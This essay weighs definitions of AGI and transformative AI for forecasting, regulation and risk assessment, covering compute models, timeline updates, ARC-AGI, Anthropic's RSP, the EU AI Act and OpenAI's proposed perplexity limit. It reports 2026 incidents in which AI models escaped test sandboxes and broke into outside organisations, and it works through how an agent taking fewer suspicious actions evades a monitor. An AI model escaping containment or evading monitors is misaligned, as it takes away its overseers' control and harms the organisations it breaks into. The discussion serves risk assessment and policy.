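Karnofsky's 2016 estimate shows that a forecast of a vague event can still be useful. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. Whether the true figure was 10% or 30% hardly mattered for Open Philanthropy's choice of priorities. In a later estimate quoted on Hadshar's page, he still gave more than 10% by 2036, and about 50% by 2060.

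The estimate is nearly impossible to grade, though. If 2036 passes without a transformation, Karnofsky won't have been wrong, since he thought that outcome more likely. Grading would be even harder if the effects took decades to appear, as in the fusion example.

Cotra tried to base the forecast on something measurable. In 2020 she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much. In outline, the chance that the training is affordable by year $t$ is

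$$P(t)=\Pr\big(R\le A(t)\big)$$

where $R$ is the computation required, which is very uncertain, and $A(t)$ is the most that anyone could pay for, adjusted for better algorithms. If the required amount were 10,000 times the largest training run so far, and $A$ grew tenfold a year, the training would be affordable in four years. If $A$ only tripled each year, it would take a little over eight.

Cotra's method gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Hadshar and the institute ran the same model with superforecasters' views on some of the inputs, keeping Cotra's estimate of $R$, and the figure for 2050 fell to about 20%. People can therefore use the model to find where they disagree. They can also use it to catch mistakes early, since 80,000 Hours notes that the superforecasters' predictions about the growth of training computation have already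 turned out to be wrong.

The method can't measure the step from computation to impact, so it assumes that a model trained with enough computation would transform the world. Cotra thought the method's forecasts were probably too optimistic for the next few years, because data or testing might delay developers, and too pessimistic for the distant future, when researchers might have found another route. The year by which she gave transformative AI a 50% chance moved from 2050 to 2040 within two years.

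The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has had similar trouble with a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder," which is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group at first linked this milestone to the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organization METR. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does.

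The group now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The group estimates how long this gain takes to double.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone accounted for a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their August forecasts were embarrassingly wrong, but they could correct them within three months, which isn't possible with a forecast of world growth in 2050.

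### Four tests of a forecasting definition

| Definition | Can a forecast be resolved? | Does it give warning? | Link to measurable inputs | Can interested parties game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Yes, if the tasks are fixed | Yes | Good | Easily, by training on the tasks |
| Efficiency | Each test can, the definition can't | Sometimes | Weak | Yes, by training on similar puzzles |
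| Potential effect on work | Only with sample tasks and a judge | Yes | Fair, through assumptions | Yes, if the developer is the judge |
| Realised effect on growth | Yes, from official statistics | Very little | Weak | Hardly |

Under Metaculus' rules, a "confident credible statement" from the developer is enough to settle a performance question without a demonstration, so the question can be resolvable and still open to gaming. Strict rules about evidence therefore matter as much as the list of tasks.

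Official growth figures are much harder to game, but they give almost no warning. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, came while US productivity was growing at an ordinary rate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on FRI's panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Forecasters who tracked that milestone got a warning that growth figures could not have given.

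In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd could make this comparison only because the forecasts were about specific abilities.

For most forecasting, I would choose a potential-effect definition like FRI's, which fixes the comparison year, the level of performance and the cost. It is closest to what people want to know about work. Its weakness is that it relies on a panel to judge whether the definition has been met. Publishing sample tasks from each occupation would help more than enlarging the panel.

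### Did ARC-AGI give early warning?

The ratings for efficiency depend partly on whether ARC Prize's tests detected important changes before other tests did. ARC Prize says ARC-AGI-1 signaled the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Scores did jump sharply in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5%.

But OpenAI had released an earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, three months before o3. It solved about 45% of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. On ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles it scored 21%, the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. The change therefore showed up first on an ordinary mathematics test. ARC-AGI-1 was more useful as confirmation, since later results on it suggested that the new method could also help with unfamiliar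 puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't seem to have been an early indicator of progress in paid work either. Scores on the Remote Labor Index were already climbing by mid-2026, before ARC-AGI-3 scores rose. When ARC-AGI-3 scores did rise, they rose so abruptly that there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

Chollet was surprised too, since ARC-AGI-3 lasted only about half as long as he had reportedly expected. In 2025 he had already cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. Astra's result is a reason to expect efficient learning sooner, but it can't be used to calculate a date for AGI, because Chollet's definition doesn't set a score at which an AI qualifies as AGI.

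### Does transformation require efficient learning?

An efficiency test would still be valuable to forecasters if AI had to learn efficiently before it could transform the economy. The argument for this requirement starts with the limits of automating today's work. Suppose AI automates 90% of the hours people now work, at almost no cost, but can never learn anything else. If everyone moves into the remaining 10%, and there are enough machines and materials, output could rise about tenfold. Any further growth would have to come from what people achieved themselves.

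Runaway growth would require AI to take on new tasks as fast as they appeared and to produce some of the ideas behind them. New products and discoveries create tasks that no AI has practiced, and if people have to do all of them, how fast they can work limits growth.

The argument is sound for growth that keeps accelerating, but a one-time gain could also be transformative. A tenfold rise over ten years is growth of about 26% a year, enough to meet Cotra's threshold for a decade, while the same rise over twenty years is about 12% a year, which falls short. Cotra also pointed out that AI could be transformative by complementing human workers, who could do the learning themselves.

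Those who think AI can manage without efficient learning reply that developers can pay for the extra training a slow learner needs. For example, a person might learn a new kind of office work in 200 hours and an AI in 200,000. The AI is a thousand times less efficient, but the developer can train one model and copy it. Training 10,000 people for the work would take 2 million hours in total, ten times as long as training the AI. For a job that employs 50 people, the human total is only 10,000 hours, so the AI's inefficiency matters again. It also matters when practice is dangerous or when nobody can simulate the work.

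Dwarkesh Patel used to stress these limits. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* described a supply chain of companies building practice environments to teach AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He thought this effort made little sense if developers were close to a human-like learner, which could pick up such skills on the job.

By November 2026, Patel had a different argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still said that poor learning holds AI back at work, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he argued that a computer can check many results in AI research, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so models could become superb at that research through massive practice and then invent better learners. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project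 made a similar prediction in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He expects AI's inefficient use of data to "melt away" soon after AI automates the research.

On this view, efficient learning arrives in the middle of the transformation, too late for a test of it to give much warning.

The weak step is inferring that fast research will produce better learners. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years and that this will make experiments much easier, but he doubts that it will make models dramatically different in nature. If he is right, automated research might produce cheaper and more reliable models that still need large amounts of practice for each new skill. That could be enough for the one-time gain, but continued acceleration would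 depend on how much new work models can practice cheaply.

So efficient learning is one route to transformation, but probably not a requirement. Runaway growth requires the ability to take on new tasks, by whatever means.

### What Patel and Erdil disagree about

In late 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, while the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040. These dates refer to different events, so the ten-year gap doesn't measure how much the two forecasts disagree. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns about this problem and lists six events that an AI "timeline" might refer to, including a new ability, an effect on the physical world, and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome.

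In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Both dates are about ability, and he doesn't say that firms will have replaced their staff by then.

Erdil's 2040 is his median for full automation. He separately gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance of the same event above 50%, so the two men really do disagree. Erdil attributed the difference to his doubt that better AI can keep speeding up AI research for long with a fixed amount of computing power and data.

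Patel's forecast is roughly comparable to the 20%, but his deadline is a little later and he gave no percentage. Comparing it with 2040 requires knowing how long Erdil expects full automation to take once AI is capable of it.

Erdil's predictions for 2027 also show how much a forecast can depend on the definition of AGI. By then he expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and AI that can control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone who defines AGI as mastery of unfamiliar games might therefore say that he expects it by 2027, provided the AI doesn't need far more practice than a person. His median date for AGI defined as full automation is thirteen years later.

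## Which definition serves risk assessment

On Erdil's forecasts, a government that waited for AGI before regulating AI would start in 2027 or 2040, depending on how it defined AGI. Neither date indicates when AI might help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's computers. To prevent such harms, people need a definition that identifies dangerous systems early enough to act.

### Dangerous systems can be narrow

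Impact definitions have an advantage in risk assessment because risk is about consequences. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that terms such as "human-level AI" imply that people should worry mainly about systems that are humanlike or very general. They prefer "transformative AI" because it covers many other systems that deserve concern. Among the definitions they collected, political scientist Allan Dafoe's suits risk assessment best: "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". It includes changes for the worse and shifts in power that leave the economy as it was.

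In a hypothetical country of 50 million people who each make ten minutes of phone calls a day, listening to every call would take about 8.3 million hours a day, which is full-time work for more than a million police officers. Software that transcribes the calls and picks out criticism of the government, at five cents per hour of audio, would cost about $417,000 a day. The software may have needed millions of hours of recordings to learn the language, and it can't play a board game or draft a contract. Under an efficiency definition, the software is nowhere near AGI, but it would give the government a power over its critics that it could never have hired enough police to exercise. It might even meet Karnofsky's condition on AI-centered technology, if the political change were large enough.

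The size of the change a definition requires still matters. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, counts AI as transformative only if it causes changes "broad enough to impact all of society". Phone surveillance in one country would probably not meet that threshold, but it could meet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest one, which covers practically irreversible change in one field. Someone responsible for preventing harm should use the lower threshold, because the higher one excludes many disasters.

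### Growth figures arrive after the harm

The surveillance software would cost about $152 million a year, or 0.015% of output in a $1 trillion economy, which is far too little to notice in the national accounts. A group that used AI to design a pathogen might spend even less, perhaps a few thousand dollars on computing and laboratory supplies. If the group succeeded, the harm would show clearly in the growth figures, but too late for anyone to prevent it.

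The main objection to using realised effects in risk assessment is that they lag behind capabilities. This diffusion lag could give society time to prepare, but Convergence Analysis warns that it may be short, since ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. The group adds that "adoption" is the wrong way to think about a powerful AI agent with goals of its own, because the pace of change would depend on the agent's goals and abilities. Such an agent could cause harm before it had any customers.

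Something a little like this happened in the summer of 2026. Faisal's *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that during tests of hacking ability in July, OpenAI's models exploited flaws in the environments meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations in a separate incident. An OpenAI agent also escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September as a result.

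At the time, the US economy was growing at an ordinary rate, and the best agents were still failing most of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Anyone who judged risk by whether economic growth had passed a threshold would have seen no reason for concern.

A learning-efficiency test might not have helped much either. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's last model before Astra, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, although another harness or an unreleased model might have produced a higher score.

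Serious AI incidents can happen before AI transforms the economy, though a handful of cases can't establish how often AI will become dangerous first. These incidents also suggest a better use for realised effects, which is to learn from small ones, such as a break-in, before something worse happens, much as airlines learn from near misses. Definitions that count only changes of historic size exclude this information.

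### Abilities that nobody tested

A safety test covers the skills that the testers thought of, on the day they tested them. Suppose they find that neither of two AI systems can operate a water plant's control software, but one would need 5,000 hours of practice to learn it and the other would need the manual and 20 hours. The finding could be out of date within a weekend for the faster learner, while it would hold for the slower one until somebody trained it to use the software.

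The best argument for using efficiency definitions in risk assessment is that testers cannot check every dangerous skill. They may have time for a hundred out of thousands, and a measure of how fast a system learns would give them some idea of the rest. It would also help them judge the common precaution of leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data, which works much less well if the model can learn the same material quickly from documents that a user supplies.

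Developers expect surprises of this general kind. In OpenAI's principles, Altman wrote that the "emergent behaviors" of AI will become increasingly difficult to predict. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Both warnings are about what a model can do when its training ends, while the water-plant example is about what it learns afterwards. A fixed list of skills can miss abilities of either kind.

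A system can acquire a dangerous skill without learning efficiently, because its developer can give it an enormous amount of practice. Hacking suits this approach because a program can check whether each attempt worked, and a developer can repeat the exercise a million times. ARC Prize made the same argument about paid work. By that reasoning, hacking should become dangerous earlier than skills that can be tested only in a laboratory.

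Practice of this kind may have contributed to the incidents. Anthropic trains models by reinforcement learning in thousands of environments, where a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic says there is evidence that flawed environments were one cause of some recent incidents. The models involved may also have been quick learners, so this doesn't settle whether practice or learning speed matters more.

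Fast learning is therefore a reason for concern, but a regulator would be wrong to treat a low ARC-AGI-3 score as evidence of safety. A system that learns slowly can still be dangerous, as the surveillance software example shows.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

Most safety policies avoid the dispute over definitions by naming specific dangerous abilities and requiring protection once a system has them or might have them. Altman takes the same approach in his principles. He discusses models that could make it easier to create a pathogen and models with better hacking skills, without making either concern depend on AGI.

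Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a company framework of this kind. It groups protective measures into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, as tianpan.co's *Measuring Agent Capabilities and Anthropic’s RSP* (2025) explains. Under the May 2025 version, a model needed the third level of protection if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That level's requirements included tighter security against model theft and stronger filters against misuse.

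Anthropic applied those protections to its model Claude Opus 4 the same month. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. The safety policy required action despite that uncertainty, whereas the Microsoft contract would have left everyone's rights unchanged until someone proved that AGI had arrived.

The weapons threshold is a performance definition for a single skill, so a model that gives excellent advice on weapons and can't do anything else would still meet it. Anthropic considers impact earlier, when it decides which skills to test, and it chose this one because of the deaths it could cause.

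The 2025 policy also had a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. This threshold is much like the Charter's definition of AGI but covers only one job at one employer, so it is far easier to apply. Anthropic has since revised the policy and continued to evaluate models under it in 2026.

The European Union's AI Act uses a different kind of trigger. It imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission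 can also designate models below that threshold.

The legal standard defines models by performance and uses computing power as a proxy for it. It doesn't require human-level ability. "General-purpose" requires only that a model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, which chatbots could already do when the Act became law in 2024. The lawmakers were concerned with effects on health, safety and society as a whole, and a widely used model could have such effects long before anyone agreed to call it AGI. But "the most advanced models" get better every year, so without the fixed number of operations, a model that is dangerous today could drop out of the category just because its rivals improved.

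A threshold based on the number of training operations can miss advanced models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the state of the art. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶, so it may not have applied to most of those models. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A computing threshold is therefore worst at identifying efficient learners, whose untested abilities should worry a regulator most.

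The incidents of 2026 exposed another gap. The Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presented this as the first test of the rules. But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree over whether the Act applies, with some arguing that its research exemption covers tests like these. If they are right, the Act's main limitation is when its duties begin rather than how it measures ability, because a duty that begins when a company puts a model on the market would come too late for a model that escapes from the laboratory before then. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently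 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), and any fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

### OpenAI's proposed speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for limits that all AI companies would share. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that he suggested perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then over $N$ pieces

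$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and lower is better. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. In machine learning this quantity is also known as loss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and then to 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the correct piece of text rose only from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%.

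Altman and Brockman took up the idea on November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and said they would rather never build it than give up human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman didn't specify where to set it, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

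Perplexity measures performance on a single task, and it has no human reference point. Someone would have to decide which score puts a model too far above people, with little evidence to go on. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. An agreement could easily set a limit of 0.70, but the people drafting it wouldn't know what a permitted model scoring 0.71 could do.

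Perplexity does have one clear advantage over counting operations, because it captures gains from using computing power more efficiently. A member of METR's staff whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks it is the better measure because much of the recent acceleration comes from those gains. If a model reaches 0.70 with a tenth of the usual computing power, perplexity rates it equal to other models that reach 0.70, while a count of operations rates it lower.

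Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. The first is that companies measure loss after a model's initial training on text but before reinforcement learning, so the measure leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures that Faisal reports for OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed.

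| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound.

The second drawback is that companies could game the measure. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost. A company near a legal limit has a reason to make its model look less capable than it is. AI tests usually have the opposite problem, because companies that want to announce AGI have a reason to raise their scores. Even without gaming, scores are hard to compare because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

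Kaplan's last objection is that limiting the first stage of training would push companies to do more of the second stage, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. The flawed environments behind some of the incidents were part of that second stage.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a limit would miss. Among models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). At that rate, a year of frontier progress would take nearly two years under a limit. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies, which would presumably put more effort into reinforcement learning if it were the only way left to improve their models.

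Kaplan's objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only limit, but less so against using it as one warning sign among several. If loss is a lower bound on capability, a very low loss is good evidence that a model is powerful. Kaplan would keep publishing the loss, along with an overall capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because other outsiders can't test models that are not on sale.

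The capability score would come from the Epoch index, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on a common scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model's results on some of the tests are enough for an estimate. This makes the index a good summary of general progress, but like any average, it could stay the same while one dangerous skill improved a great deal.

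### Different purposes need different measures

| Purpose | Best measure | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Tests of dangerous abilities, and how much AI speeds up AI research | Dangers that nobody thought to test |
| Legal trigger | A stated dangerous ability, with an independent tester | Models that the law exempts or the tester can't reach |
| Preparing for job loss | Share of a fixed year's work that AI can do, plus data on its use | Jobs that change without disappearing |
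| Loss-of-control risk | Ability to evade monitoring, and learning efficiency | Whether a system would try |

Realised effects are more useful for early warning when measured close to where they begin. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first is a realised effect on paid work, but it would appear years before any effect in the growth figures, because the developer uses its AI before customers do. The weakness is that Anthropic does the measuring, so it plans to let outside evaluators check the numbers.

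A legal trigger should rest on a measure that leaves little to dispute, which the AGI clause lacked. Computing power is easy to count, so it can be used to select which models an independent tester examines. The duties that apply should then depend on the test result. A law could also require companies to report any model's escape from a test environment immediately, regardless of its score or whether it was on the market.

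People preparing for job loss can wait longer for evidence, because a government can compensate a worker after a layoff but can't undo a pandemic. They still need lower thresholds than the usual definitions provide. Convergence Analysis suggests that AI could transform society once it "automates a large fraction of current tasks", and surveys often set the threshold at 80% or more. In the imaginary town of 25 workers, programming takes up only 8% of the hours. If two people did all the programming and no other work, both would lose their jobs when AI took it over, even though this would fall far short of any definition of transformative AI. An employment ministry would do better to track AI's abilities and adoption in each occupation.

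Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Learning efficiency matters more here than for the other purposes, since an agent that has left its test environment is in a setting its developers never trained it for. An agent that needs fewer actions is also harder to catch. If a monitor has a 2% chance of noticing each suspicious action, it has a 98% chance of catching an agent that needs 200 of them, but more than a one-in-three chance of missing an agent that needs only 50. GPT-6 Astra's low move counts on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore relevant to safety, even though grid games are very different from a company's network.

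In 2026, some of the best evidence on whether an agent would try to escape without being told to came from actual escapes. Neither a low move count nor a test of evasion shows whether an agent would do this.
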